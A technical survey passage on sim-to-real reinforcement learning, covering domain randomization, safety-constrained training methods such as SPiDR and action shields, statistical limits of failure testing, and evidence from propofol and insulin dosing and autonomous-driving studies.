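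A motor usually delivers less torque at high speed, so a simulator that allows full torque at every speed can teach the policy to attempt impossible movements. Many simulators also pause the physics while the policy calculates its next action, whereas a real robot keeps moving. Lee recommends measuring the delay from sensor to motor and reproducing it, including its variation. Correcting the torque limit and the delay doesn't require an exaggerated range. On the dry test road, if a brake test shows that grip is between 0.78 and 0.82, the car can start braking at 26.1 metres instead of the 29.1 metres needed for a range that extends down to 0.7.

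Designers can also alternate between measurement and training. In 2018, Chebotar and colleagues introduced SimOpt, which repeatedly trains a policy in a randomized simulator, runs it on the real robot, and adjusts the distribution of simulator parameters so that simulated motion matches the recorded motion more closely. Because the real runs determine the parameter ranges, designers do not have to guess them in advance.

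Ferede and colleagues' experiments with racing drones provide some of the best hardware evidence for combining measurement with narrow randomization. Measurement alone was not enough in real flights, but randomizing over a range of 10 per cent around the measured values worked better than using a range of 30 per cent. The study had no unmeasured drones for comparison, so it does not show how much the measurements contributed.

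The main objection is that measurement misses effects nobody thought to measure. On the powertrain test bench, the learned correction suppressed the shaking less well than it had in simulation. The researchers suspected that the motor had extra friction and that the springs' force was not proportional to their stretch. The simulator included neither effect, and a narrow range around accurate masses and damping values would not have covered them. A wider range might have compensated, but only if the added variation called for the same correction as the missing effects.

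Kumar and colleagues add that fitting a motor model requires new data for every new machine. Their adaptive policy walked on the real A1 robot without this calibration, so measuring first isn't always necessary. Measurement also helps little with conditions that change after the test. A designer can weigh a robot once and then use a narrow range for its mass, but a brake test in July doesn't justify leaving January ice out of the simulator.

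## Safety limits and the testing of rare failures

A policy can earn a high average return across a widened simulator and still crash on every icy road, as in the example of the late-braking car. The designers could raise the crash penalty or simulate ice more often, but they would have to guess by how much. Instead, they can set a limit on crashes, train the policy to stay within it, and test whether it does.

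### Limits on average and limits in every world

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step yields a cost as well as a reward, and the designers set a limit b on the expected total cost. For the car, a collision could cost 1 and everything else 0, so that the expected cost is the probability of a crash. If C(π, θ) is the expected cost of policy π in world θ, the problem is to

maximise E over θ ~ ρ of [ J(π, θ) ] subject to E over θ ~ ρ of [ C(π, θ) ] ≤ b.

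One common training method penalizes the cost, raising the penalty while the simulated cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost falls below. In another method, each update reduces the cost if it is above the limit and raises the return otherwise.

A limit on the average does not protect every world. Suppose b is 0.1 per cent and ice appears in 0.05 per cent of simulated stops. The late-braking car meets the limit, because it crashes only on ice. A stricter version of the problem requires

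C(π, θ) ≤ b for every θ in Θ.

Late braking breaks this limit because its probability of crashing on ice is 100 per cent. But as in worst-case training, a single impossible road in Θ would make every policy fail.

Exaggerating the frequency of ice makes the average limit stricter on ice, for the same reason that it lowered the earlier limit on losses there. The crash probability on ice can be at most the average limit b divided by the frequency of ice in training. If ice occurs in 0.05 per cent of stops, this maximum is 2, which is no restriction because a probability cannot exceed 1, but if ice occurs in half of them, the maximum is 0.2 per cent. However, the simulated crash rate then no longer estimates the real one.

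Neither version guarantees anything about a real system that differs from every simulated one. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a small difference can matter. In a simple case of its example, the limit allows the agent to enter a rewarding but costly state 55 per cent of the time. A risky action leads there 55 per cent of the time in simulation and 60 per cent in reality, while a safer action does so 50 per cent of the time in simulation and 55 per cent in reality. Training chooses the risky action, which meets the limit in simulation but breaks it in reality. Drawing some simulated worlds more often than others does not help, because they all underestimate the danger.

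### SPiDR

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, makes the simulated cost deliberately pessimistic wherever the randomized simulators disagree. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulated worlds and run the current policy in each, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. At every step, take the same state and action and calculate the next state in n other randomly drawn worlds.
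3. Measure the disagreement D(s, a) by adding up the variances of all the components of the predicted next state.
4. Replace the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + κD(s, a), where the weight κ sets the degree of pessimism.
5. Train the policy to maximise its average return while the average of this larger cost stays within the limit.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the grip may be 0.8 or 0.2. Full braking for a tenth of a second slows it to 19.2 metres per second on the dry road and 19.8 on ice, so the worlds disagree. Gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² needs a grip of only about 0.15, so the speed falls to 19.85 in both worlds and the disagreement is zero. The extra cost therefore encourages the car to brake gently from about 133 metres away, which is safe on both roads. SPiDR can thus be too conservative, since a car on a dry road does not need to brake so early.

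The guarantee starts from a bound on the real cost:

C(π, real) ≤ E over θ ~ ρ of [ C(π, θ) ] + γL/(1 − γ) × G.

G is the average distance between the simulated and real next states, and L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. With γ = 0.99, G is multiplied by 99L, so small errors at each step can add up to a large underestimate of the cost. If the extra cost is at least as large as this last term, a policy that meets the limit in training also meets it in reality.

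Nobody can measure G without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. As and colleagues prove that this substitution works with high probability if κ is large enough, the real system is close to the average of the simulated systems, and the simulated systems do not vary too widely. If every simulator shares the same flaw, such as brakes that respond instantly, their disagreement does not reveal it. If the ranges are greatly exaggerated, the simulators disagree about conditions that the designers already know to be unrealistic, which makes the policy more cautious.

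The proof also requires the expected cost to change smoothly with the state. A yes-or-no collision cost violates this condition in the simple braking model, because braking a centimetre too late turns a safe stop into a crash. A cost proportional to the energy of the impact would satisfy it, and the researchers used such a cost for obstacles in their race-car experiments.

The SPiDR experiments used a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1's safety limit capped the number of time steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limits in simulation but clearly exceeded them on both real robots, while SPiDR's policies met them on both. SPiDR's policies also did better at the race car's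 task, because the ordinary policies drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of return when moved from simulation to the real robot.

Two further experiments tested simpler remedies on the race car. In simulation, the researchers widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with ordinary domain randomization still exceeded the safety limit. The test simulator included tyre forces that the training simulator lacked, and probably no throttle setting could reproduce them. On the real car, the researchers lowered the training limit to zero but tested against the original limit. This reduced the cost, but not enough to meet the original limit, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met a limit of zero.

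SPiDR met the safety limit in each of six simulated tasks, while ordinary randomization met it in none of them. Five of these tests varied properties that training had held fixed, such as the length of a walking robot's torso. These five are good evidence that SPiDR's safety can carry over to new kinds of variation, but they do not show how ordinary randomization would have done if training had varied those properties too.

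On hardware, the researchers start with a large κ and lower it over several runs until the cost is close to the limit. The first run can be safe if the initial κ is large enough, but the final balance between safety and performance depends on this tuning. Each policy had only five trials on the car or ten on the Go1, which is enough to reveal a large difference in average cost but far too few to rule out rare failures.

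### A safety critic with action shields

SPiDR affects only training, and the finished policy runs by itself. A shield instead checks each action while the robot is moving and changes any that look dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a shield and a walking policy together for a simulated Unitree Go2.

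The shield relies on five safety critics, networks that score how likely the robot is to stay up over the next H steps. It combines their scores using a tail average (CVaR) that emphasises the lowest ones. From one step to the next, the combined score may lose at most half of its margin above a threshold of 0.5, so a score of 0.9 may fall no lower than 0.7. When the policy's action would break this rule, the shield makes roughly the smallest change to the action that the critics predict will satisfy the rule. The policy receives a penalty for actions that the shield changes, so it learns to need fewer corrections.

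Falls become rare as the policy improves, and a critic trained on few falls may lose its ability to predict them. Ju and colleagues therefore stored dangerous examples separately and drew 80 per cent of each training batch from them. This exaggerates the frequency of danger, so the critic's score is likely to overstate the real chance of a fall. The score may still be a good warning, but designers should not read it as a failure rate.

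The robot trained on flat ground with varied masses, motors, sensor noise, delays and pushes. The researchers then tested it with pushes twice as large and, separately, with large errors in the motor commands, and repeated both tests on uneven ground. They varied how often each disturbance occurred and reported success and return separately. The shielded policy was generally the most robust, ahead of a policy with domain randomization alone and one with a shield that looked only one step ahead. Its advantage was greatest when disturbances were frequent. Under frequent command errors, the policy without a shield failed almost every time.

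A longer horizon gave earlier warning but made the critic harder to train and the robot more cautious. Of the horizons tested (1, 10, 25 and 50 steps), 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. Half a second would be too short for the braking car, which needs about ten seconds to stop on ice with a grip of 0.2. The critic typically warned of a fall 25 to 30 steps ahead. It is less clear how often the critic missed a fall, because the reported accuracy of about 60 per cent is inconsistent with the much lower error rates reported beside it. All the tests were in simulation.

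### What a run without failures proves

Testers can put a limit on the failure rate even if they never observe a failure. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that would still produce a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

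This statement applies only to the distribution the trials came from. If all 3,000 stops took place in summer, the result does not show how the car performs on ice. Even a realistic test can miss a serious weakness. If 0.05 per cent of stops are on ice, there is a 22 per cent chance that 3,000 stops will include none on ice. A car that crashes on every icy road could therefore pass, and its overall failure rate would still be below 0.1 per cent.

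The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers run 100 stops in each of 30 simulated worlds, and whether the car crashes depends entirely on the world. They have effectively run only 30 trials, so seeing no crashes shows only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

Very low failure rates make this kind of testing impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, considered a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be confident that the car is good enough, the company would need to test it for at least 100 million miles, and by the formula above, for about 300 million miles without a crash. In their own experiments, a simulated humanoid had to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing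 would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one failure.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Testers can shorten the process by choosing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting the result with importance weights, as in training. Suppose ice occurs in 0.05 per cent of real stops but in half of 1,000 test stops, and the car crashes in 10 of the 500 icy ones and in none of the others. Each icy crash again has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated real rate is

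10 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or one crash in 100,000 stops. Random testing would take about 100,000 stops to produce one such crash.

This estimate can create false confidence. The 500 dry stops without a crash show only that the crash rate on dry roads is below about 0.6 per cent, and that limit is 600 times the estimated total crash rate. Concentrating tests on ice saves time only if the testers have good evidence that dry roads are safe.

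Uesato and colleagues used a neural network to predict which starting conditions were likely to lead to failure. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on failures of its earlier, weaker versions. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions at their real frequencies and kept each one with a probability based on the square root of its predicted chance of failure. For example, they kept 10 per cent of conditions with a 1 per cent chance of failure, and 1 per cent of those with a 0.01 per cent chance. They then weighted the results to correct for this selection.

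| Task | Goal | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated driving | estimate the rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Simulated humanoid | find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Simulated humanoid | estimate the rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure is much easier than estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure. The method assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. If the network predicts too low a chance of failure for a dangerous condition, the test will seldom include that condition and will often underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues checked for this by running millions of random episodes, which would be impossible with a real car.

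Unlike ice, other drivers react to the car. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train the vehicles around the car under test, rather than the car itself. These vehicles learned from recorded traffic which dangerous manoeuvres to make. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so they learn little from it. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the researchers removed long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light. The training is called "dense" because nearly all the remaining data are relevant to safety.

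Feng and colleagues wanted an unbiased estimate of the car's safety, so they had to weight dangerous manoeuvres by how likely they were in normal traffic. An adversary in training, by contrast, looks for the most damaging push regardless of its likelihood. They report that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their tests included a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic added through augmented reality.

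Testing a car in risky scenarios makes its weaknesses easier to find, but the collision rate does not estimate risk in normal traffic unless it is corrected for how often those scenarios occur. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), a scenario generator raised one simulated collision rate from 1.7 to 20 per cent in 1,000 runs.

As in training, the correction depends on knowing the real frequencies. If ice is 20 times as common as the testers assume, their estimate of the crash rate on ice-prone roads is too low by the same factor. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that a traffic model can reproduce ordinary driving well and still get the rate of dangerous events wrong, because recorded traffic contains so few of them. It adjusts the probabilities of different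 human errors until the simulated frequency of each type of crash matches crash statistics. The calculation assumes that the number of crashes an error causes rises in proportion to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the adjustment must be done in several rounds.

### Keeping test conditions out of training

Testing an agent only on conditions that caused failures in training can miss failures under other conditions. Uesato and colleagues restarted their agents from such conditions and often found new failures quickly. But one humanoid had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed in others, so this test alone would have led testers to conclude that it was safe.

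Testing a policy on new random draws from the training range shows whether it is competent across that range. To test whether it also works outside that range, designers need conditions that training did not include, such as the uneven ground in the shield experiment or the tyre forces in the race-car simulator. If they add the conditions of a failed test to training, they need new conditions for the next test.

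Choosing a policy by its test results can spoil the test in a similar way. A policy that fails in 0.1 per cent of trials has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the designers test 20 such policies, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. They should therefore test the chosen policy again on fresh trials before claiming that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

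*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses test results to guide further training. The method calculates a cautious and a generous estimate of the region in which the policy is safe, then retrains the policy on states between the two. On a simulated four-legged robot, this narrowed the bounds on the probability of breaking a safety rule from 11–41 per cent to 9–18 per cent. The method helps to direct training, but a failure rate of up to 18 per cent would be unacceptable in most tasks where failure has serious consequences.

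### Separate scores for typical and extreme cases

A single score depends heavily on how many extreme cases the test contains. If a policy is tested on 1,000 typical conditions and 1,000 extreme ones, but only one in 1,000 real cases is extreme, then extreme conditions appear in the test at 500 times their real frequency.

| Policy | Failures in typical cases | Failures in extreme cases | Combined test failure rate | Estimated real failure rate |
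|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 5.0% | 0.01% |
| B | 50 | 20 | 3.5% | 5.0% |

Policy B looks better on the combined test but would fail about 500 times as often in reality. The estimated real failure rate is also not enough by itself, because a policy that failed in every extreme case and no typical one would have a rate of only 0.1 per cent. Designers might find that rate acceptable if they did not know that all the failures occurred in extreme cases. Separate scores let them see whether exaggerated training has improved behaviour in extreme cases and how much it has reduced performance in typical ones.

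## Evidence from drug dosing, driving and flight

Researchers have tried varied training for drug dosing, driving and flight, where a mistake can kill someone or destroy a machine. The main studies test whole systems, and none compares a deliberately exaggerated range of simulator parameters with a plausible one while keeping the rest of the training the same. The closest comparisons change how often difficult traffic appears or how varied an agent's opponents are.

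### Propofol and the simulated patient

Propofol keeps patients unconscious during surgery. Too little can leave them aware of the operation, and too much can make them physically unstable. In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020) trained a small neural network to choose the dose every five seconds, based on a simulated measurement of the patient's level of unconsciousness.

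Their patient model has three parts. The first follows the drug as it moves between the blood and two groups of tissues, one that exchanges it quickly and one that exchanges it slowly. The patient's age, height and weight determine how fast it moves. The second part delays the drug's arrival in the brain. The third converts the concentration in the brain, x, into a level of unconsciousness, y:

y = x^γ / (C^γ + x^γ).

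A value of 0 means fully conscious and 1 means brain death. C is the concentration at which y is 0.5, and γ determines how abruptly the patient loses consciousness as the concentration rises.

The model also has a generic patient, a single set of values that serves as its nominal conditions. Schamberg and colleagues drew the simulated patients uniformly from the ranges below. In the last column, 0 per cent is the bottom of the range and 100 per cent is the top.

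| Parameter | Generic patient | Range | Generic patient's place in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 170 cm | 160–190 cm | 33% |
| Weight | 70 kg | 50–100 kg | 40% |
| Age | 30 years | 18–90 years | 17% |
| Rate of transfer to the brain | 0.17 per minute | 0.128–0.213 per minute | 49% |
| γ | 5 | 5–9 | 0% |
| C | 2.5 | 2–6 | 13% |

These patients respond differently to the same concentration. At x = 2.5, the generic patient has a level of 0.5. A patient with C = 6 and γ = 5 has a level of 0.01 and is almost fully awake, while one with C = 2 and γ = 9 has a level of 0.88. No single dose would suit all of them. However, the agent observes the effect of each dose and can correct the next one, whereas the braking car may detect the ice too late to stop.

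Schamberg and colleagues do not explain how they chose the ranges, so it is unclear whether the ranges exceed real variation. The weight range is narrower than in reality, since many adults weigh more than 100 kilograms. But if the simulator draws height and weight independently, it can produce extreme combinations, such as a patient who is 190 centimetres tall and weighs 50 kilograms, with a body mass index below 14.

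### Why each batch used one patient

Schamberg and colleagues trained the agent with the cross-entropy method, which learns from an agent's best runs. In each batch, they simulated 16 cases, kept the best 30 per cent, and adjusted the network to make the doses in those cases more likely. They then drew a new patient for the next batch.

All 16 cases in a batch had the same patient and target levels, but they still differed because the agent chose its doses partly at random and the measurements contained noise. If the patients had differed too, the best cases would have tended to be those with the easiest patients. The agent would then have copied whatever it did with them, even if it had dosed a difficult patient more skilfully. This bias towards easy patients would have defeated the purpose of varying them. EPOpt is intentionally biased the other way. It trains on the worst tenth of runs,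 which come mostly from difficult worlds.

Keeping the patient fixed also means the agent trains on fewer patients. Training ran for at most 4,000 batches, so it included no more than 4,000 patients in up to 64,000 cases.

### Comparison with a conventional controller

Schamberg and colleagues tested the trained agent on 1,000 simulated patients and compared it with a PID controller, a standard device that sets the dose from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. For each patient, they calculated the median percentage error over the whole case. The median across patients was 1.7 per cent for the agent and 3.4 per cent for the controller. The agent was at least 5 per cent off target for 6.0 per cent of the time, and the controller for 12.4 per cent.

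Both errors are small. At a target level of 0.5, an error of 3.4 per cent is 0.017, which is about one standard deviation of the simulated measurement noise. The medians are also a poor guide to the patients who did worst. In the worst case for each method, the level of unconsciousness swung above and below the target.

The comparison favoured the agent in two ways. Schamberg and colleagues tuned the PID controller on the generic patient alone, and they acknowledge that another tuning method might have improved it. The agent also received more information, including a prediction of how the drug concentration in the brain would change over the next 30 seconds. Schamberg and colleagues attribute the agent's better results to this extra information. They did not train a second agent on the generic patient alone, so nobody can tell how much training on varied patients contributed.

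Tuning the controller on the generic patient was probably less unfair than that patient's place at the edge of two ranges suggests. At a level of 0.5, the steepness of the response curve is γ/(4C), which is 0.5 for the generic patient and between 0.21 and 1.13 for the others. About 38 per cent of the simulated patients have a steeper response than the generic one, so it is not extreme in this respect. However, a change in concentration affects the patients with the steepest responses more than twice as much as the generic patient, and a controller tuned on one patient cannot allow for that in advance.

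This calculation also shows a weakness in the sampling. The simulator drew γ and C independently, as in the earlier example of icy roads on warm days, although both affect the steepness of the curve. The agent's error depended strongly on C, and Schamberg and colleagues suggest that drawing the two parameters jointly might reduce this apparent dependence. Without data on how γ and C vary together in real patients, nobody knows whether the steepest combinations occur.

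The test patients came from the same ranges as the training patients, so the results are evidence that the agent performs well within those ranges, but not that the ranges cover real patients. Schamberg and colleagues plotted the agent's error against each parameter and found that height and age made little difference, but they did not report separate scores for typical and extreme patients.

### Recorded operations and later work

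*Continuous action deep reinforcement learning for propofol dosing during general anesthesia* (Schamberg, Badgeley and colleagues, 2022) trained an improved agent that could choose any infusion rate. Its median error on simulated patients was 1.9 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for a PID controller, but its errors varied more, with a reported spread of 1.8 compared with 1.1.

They then ran the agent on records of nine real operations. Its recommended doses were consistent with those the anaesthesiologist gave, which is some evidence that it behaves sensibly on real patients' measurements. But the agent did not control the infusion, so the records cannot show how those patients would have responded to its doses. Nine cases are also too few to rule out rare errors. Even if none had contained a dangerous recommendation, the true proportion of operations with one could have been as high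 as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Personalized Automated Anesthesia Control* (2025) uses a stronger comparison than the earlier work. Its agent controls both propofol and the painkiller remifentanil. The agent also receives the patient's demographic data, which changes how the network processes the physiological signals, so it can give different doses to patients whose known characteristics differ. In the simulator, it performed about as well as a PID controller tuned by an automatic search, although the agent had a broader objective. The earlier agents' clear advantage may therefore have depended partly on how well the competing controllers were tuned.

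### Insulin at mealtimes

People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to take with a meal. The standard formula is

dose = carbohydrate/ICR + (glucose − target)/ISF − active insulin,

where ICR is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers and ISF is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to multiply each of the three terms by a factor between 0.2 and 2. If all three factors are 1, the agent gives the same dose as the calculator. Like the limited corrections to a conventional controller described earlier, this restricts how far the agent can depart from normal practice.

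Zhu and colleagues used 10 adults and 10 adolescents from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical trials. They added several kinds of daily variation:

- Meal times varied with a standard deviation of 30 minutes.
- Meal sizes varied by 10 per cent around 70, 110 and 90 grams of carbohydrate.
- Patients misjudged the carbohydrate, with estimates that apparently ranged from 70 to 110 per cent of the true amount.
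- Sensitivity to insulin rose and fell by 30 per cent.

The variability was meant to imitate real life, so this is ordinary randomization. In some respects the simulator varied less than reality, since Zhu and colleagues mention exercise, illness and faulty sensor readings as sources of error still to be dealt with.

Each of the 20 patients had a separate policy. An agent was first trained on an average patient, then copied for each patient and trained for another 180 simulated days. This avoids a single policy that is a compromise between different patients, but it requires six months of data from each person. The tests lasted 90 days and used new random meals from the same daily pattern.

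| Patients | Method | Time in target range | Time with low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | standard calculator | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Adults | trained agent | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| Adolescents | standard calculator | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| Adolescents | trained agent | 61.6% | 4.3% |

The agent increased time in the target glucose range by about 1.6 hours a day for both groups. For adults, it also reduced the time with dangerously low glucose from about 79 minutes a day to 27.

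As with propofol, the results do not show that the added variation caused the improvement. Zhu and colleagues did not train an agent without this variation, and their calculator used fixed settings. The agent also received the time of each meal and more of the recent glucose history than the calculator did, so it may have learned the daily rise and fall in insulin sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues reported separate results for adults and adolescents, but not for ordinary and difficult days. They note that the improvement was smaller in some extreme situations, such as when a patient very sensitive to insulin eats a high-carbohydrate meal.

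### How algorithms cope with varied patients

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared various algorithms in *DTR-Bench* on four simulated treatments: chemotherapy, combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy, sepsis care and insulin dosing. They argue that most medical simulators give every patient the same parameters, so an agent can earn a high reward by memorising what works in that simulator. Their own simulators can draw each patient's parameters from a range, add measurement noise and hide some of the readings.

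The algorithms performed worse when patients varied and measurements were noisy. Some lost much more than others, and some never settled on a policy. The drop could have occurred even if varied training did no harm, because treating different patients from noisy measurements is harder and even the best possible policy might score lower. To measure any harm, Luo and colleagues would have to test agents trained with and without variation on the same typical patients.

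In the same benchmark, Luo and colleagues found that giving agents a history of observations did not consistently improve performance. In principle, an agent can use earlier observations to infer how a patient responds to a drug, as a walking robot can infer its load. The agents may have had trouble using the extra information, as the racing-drone policies apparently did when Ferede and colleagues gave them each drone's parameters.

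### How far to trust a simulated patient

Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019) at the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed simulated patients used to develop devices that adjust treatment automatically. Their review, *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, distinguishes calibration from validation. Calibration means adjusting a model until it fits the data. Validation means comparing the model's predictions with real data, preferably data not used to build it. A good fit after calibration is weaker evidence, because researchers chose the parameters to produce it.

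Exaggerated variability makes validation harder. Several groups took an existing model of how blood pressure responds to a drug and changed its parameters to represent patients with unusual sensitivity. According to Parvinian and colleagues, these groups rarely provided evidence that the model's output was still physiologically realistic across the wider range. A model that describes ordinary patients well may be wrong for extreme ones, and an agent trained on it could learn to treat responses that no real patient would have.

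A partial check is to examine the simulated patients' behaviour as well as their parameters. In one study, the researcher created 100 patients with low blood volume and checked whether their blood pressure and related measurements were reasonable. The model left out urine production, as he acknowledged, and no choice of parameters would have corrected for its effect on blood volume.

The evidence a model needs depends on its use. Parvinian and colleagues accept less rigorous evidence for a model used in early controller design than for one used to decide which patients may use the device. A simulated patient can therefore be good enough for training an agent but not for proving that the agent is safe. When the same simulator is used for training and testing, as in the propofol and insulin studies, an error in its equations affects both the agent and the test.

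### Training a driver on difficult scenes

Most real driving is easy. Waymo, a self-driving car company, found that its car was the only road user moving in about half of a random sample of its recordings. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a driving agent would improve if difficult scenes made up more of its training. The agent learned by imitation, copying expert driving instead of maximising a reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

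Bronstein and colleagues divided more than 14,000 hours of driving into over five million ten-second scenes. They scored each scene's difficulty with a separate network that had learned from simulations of other driving systems which scenes tended to end in a collision or near miss. They then sorted the scenes into ten equal groups by difficulty and changed how often training drew from each group, so training exaggerated only the frequency of real scenes.

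The table gives results for 20,000 test scenes at their real frequencies, averaged over ten training runs. A failure means colliding, leaving the road or leaving the planned route. Progress is the distance covered along the route compared with the expert driver's.

| Training scenes | Share from the hardest tenth | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
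| Easiest tenth only | 0% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth only | 100% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Fixed weighting towards hard scenes | 57% | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift towards hard scenes | 10%, rising to about 35% | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Exaggerating the frequency of hard scenes reduced collisions even when the test used real frequencies. An agent trained on a random tenth of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it, which suggests that the agent learned little from additional easy scenes. The gradual shift gave the fewest failures. Its advantage over the random sample is about twice the combined standard error, so it is probably real but may be smaller than measured.

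Bronstein and colleagues also scored each difficulty group separately and found a drawback that was not visible in the averages. The agents trained on the hardest tenth or with the fixed weighting had far fewer collisions in hard scenes. In easier scenes, they did no better than the agent trained on a random sample, and sometimes worse, mainly because they left the road or the planned route more often. Bronstein and colleagues attribute this to easy scenes having become too rare in training, an example of dilution. The gradual shift largely avoided the problem by starting with all the groups in equal proportions. An agent trained on both the easiest and hardest tenths also did well, with a failure rate of 2.94 per cent, but it had twice as much data.

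In most of the tests, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the agent. In a further test with busier scenes and reactive vehicles, the agent trained with the fixed weighting failed in 2.1 per cent of scenes, compared with 3.1 per cent for the agent trained on the random sample. But it made much less progress, at 75.5 per cent compared with 84.6 per cent. This could mean that it drove more cautiously, although Bronstein and colleagues say the difference needs more investigation.

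### When correcting the frequencies made driving worse

Bronstein and colleagues also tested importance weighting. They drew scenes more often from groups where the agent was currently doing badly, then weighted each scene to correct for the uneven sampling. For a partial correction, they used the square root of the weight.

| Emphasis on hard scenes | Collisions, no correction | Partial correction | Full correction |
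|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.32% | 1.39% | 1.63% |
| Strong | 1.06% | 1.47% | 1.99% |

Both versions had a lower collision rate than the agent trained on a random sample (1.50 per cent) without correction, but a higher rate with full correction. Full correction therefore removed the benefit of the extra practice and, with the strong emphasis, clearly did harm.

One likely reason is unstable training. With the strong emphasis, at least three-quarters of the scenes came from the hardest group, so each of those scenes had a weight of about 0.13 or less. The other scenes were rare and had large weights, so a few of them could dominate an update.

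The other likely reason is that the objective did not measure what the researchers cared about most. Full correction restores the average quality of imitation on real roads. A small difference from the expert matters little on an empty road but can cause a crash in heavy traffic, and the imitation objective does not automatically penalize it more there. Extra practice on hard scenes may have made up for this until the correction cancelled its effect. The braking car has the same problem when its crash penalty is too low.

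### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

A simulator can also make other drivers more dangerous as the agent learns. In *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the path of one vehicle in each of 500 recorded traffic scenes so that it was likely to hit the agent's car. They used 400 scenes for reinforcement learning and kept 100 for testing.

For each scene, a network trained on real traffic proposes 32 possible paths for the other vehicle and estimates how likely each one is. The method then compares these with the agent's last five runs through the same scene. It chooses the path with the highest value of

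probability of the path × probability that it hits the agent.

Suppose one path has a probability of 0.1 and would have hit the agent in three of the five runs, while another has a probability of 0.02 and would have hit it in all five. If the runs count equally, the scores are 0.06 and 0.02, so the method chooses the first path. An ordinary adversary would choose the second because it always causes a crash. The method therefore keeps the danger fairly realistic, although it still greatly exaggerates how often danger occurs.

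Zhang and colleagues compared this with training on unaltered recorded traffic, training against attacks that followed simple rules, and training against realistic attacks prepared beforehand. They tested every agent in recorded traffic and in traffic altered to attack it.

| Training traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
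| Recorded | 72.9% | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| Realistic attacks prepared in advance | 68.9% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Realistic attacks that follow the agent | 72.5% | 13.4% | 28.2% |

Training with CAT reduced crashes in both kinds of traffic with almost no loss of progress in recorded traffic. Training on rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but that agent completed much less of each route, which Zhang and colleagues describe as overconservative. Most of the apparent benefit of the rule-based attacks came from driving less, since a car that covers less distance has fewer chances to crash. The agent trained on recorded traffic crashed about 27 times per 100 full routes' worth of progress, compared with 25 times for the agent trained on rule-based attacks and 19 for the one trained with CAT.

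This is good evidence that practising in dangerous traffic need not make an agent worse at ordinary driving. The test in dangerous traffic is less convincing, because CAT also generated that traffic and its agent had practised against similar attacks. All the tests were in simulation, and a crash rate of 13 per cent is far too high for a real car.

The comparison also lacks an important control. The CAT agent met new versions of each scene throughout training, while the first agent met the same 400 recordings, so some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety rather than the greater danger. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the effect of ordinary randomization from that of exaggeration by also drawing paths from the same traffic network at their estimated probabilities, without favouring those that cause a crash.

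### Varied opponents

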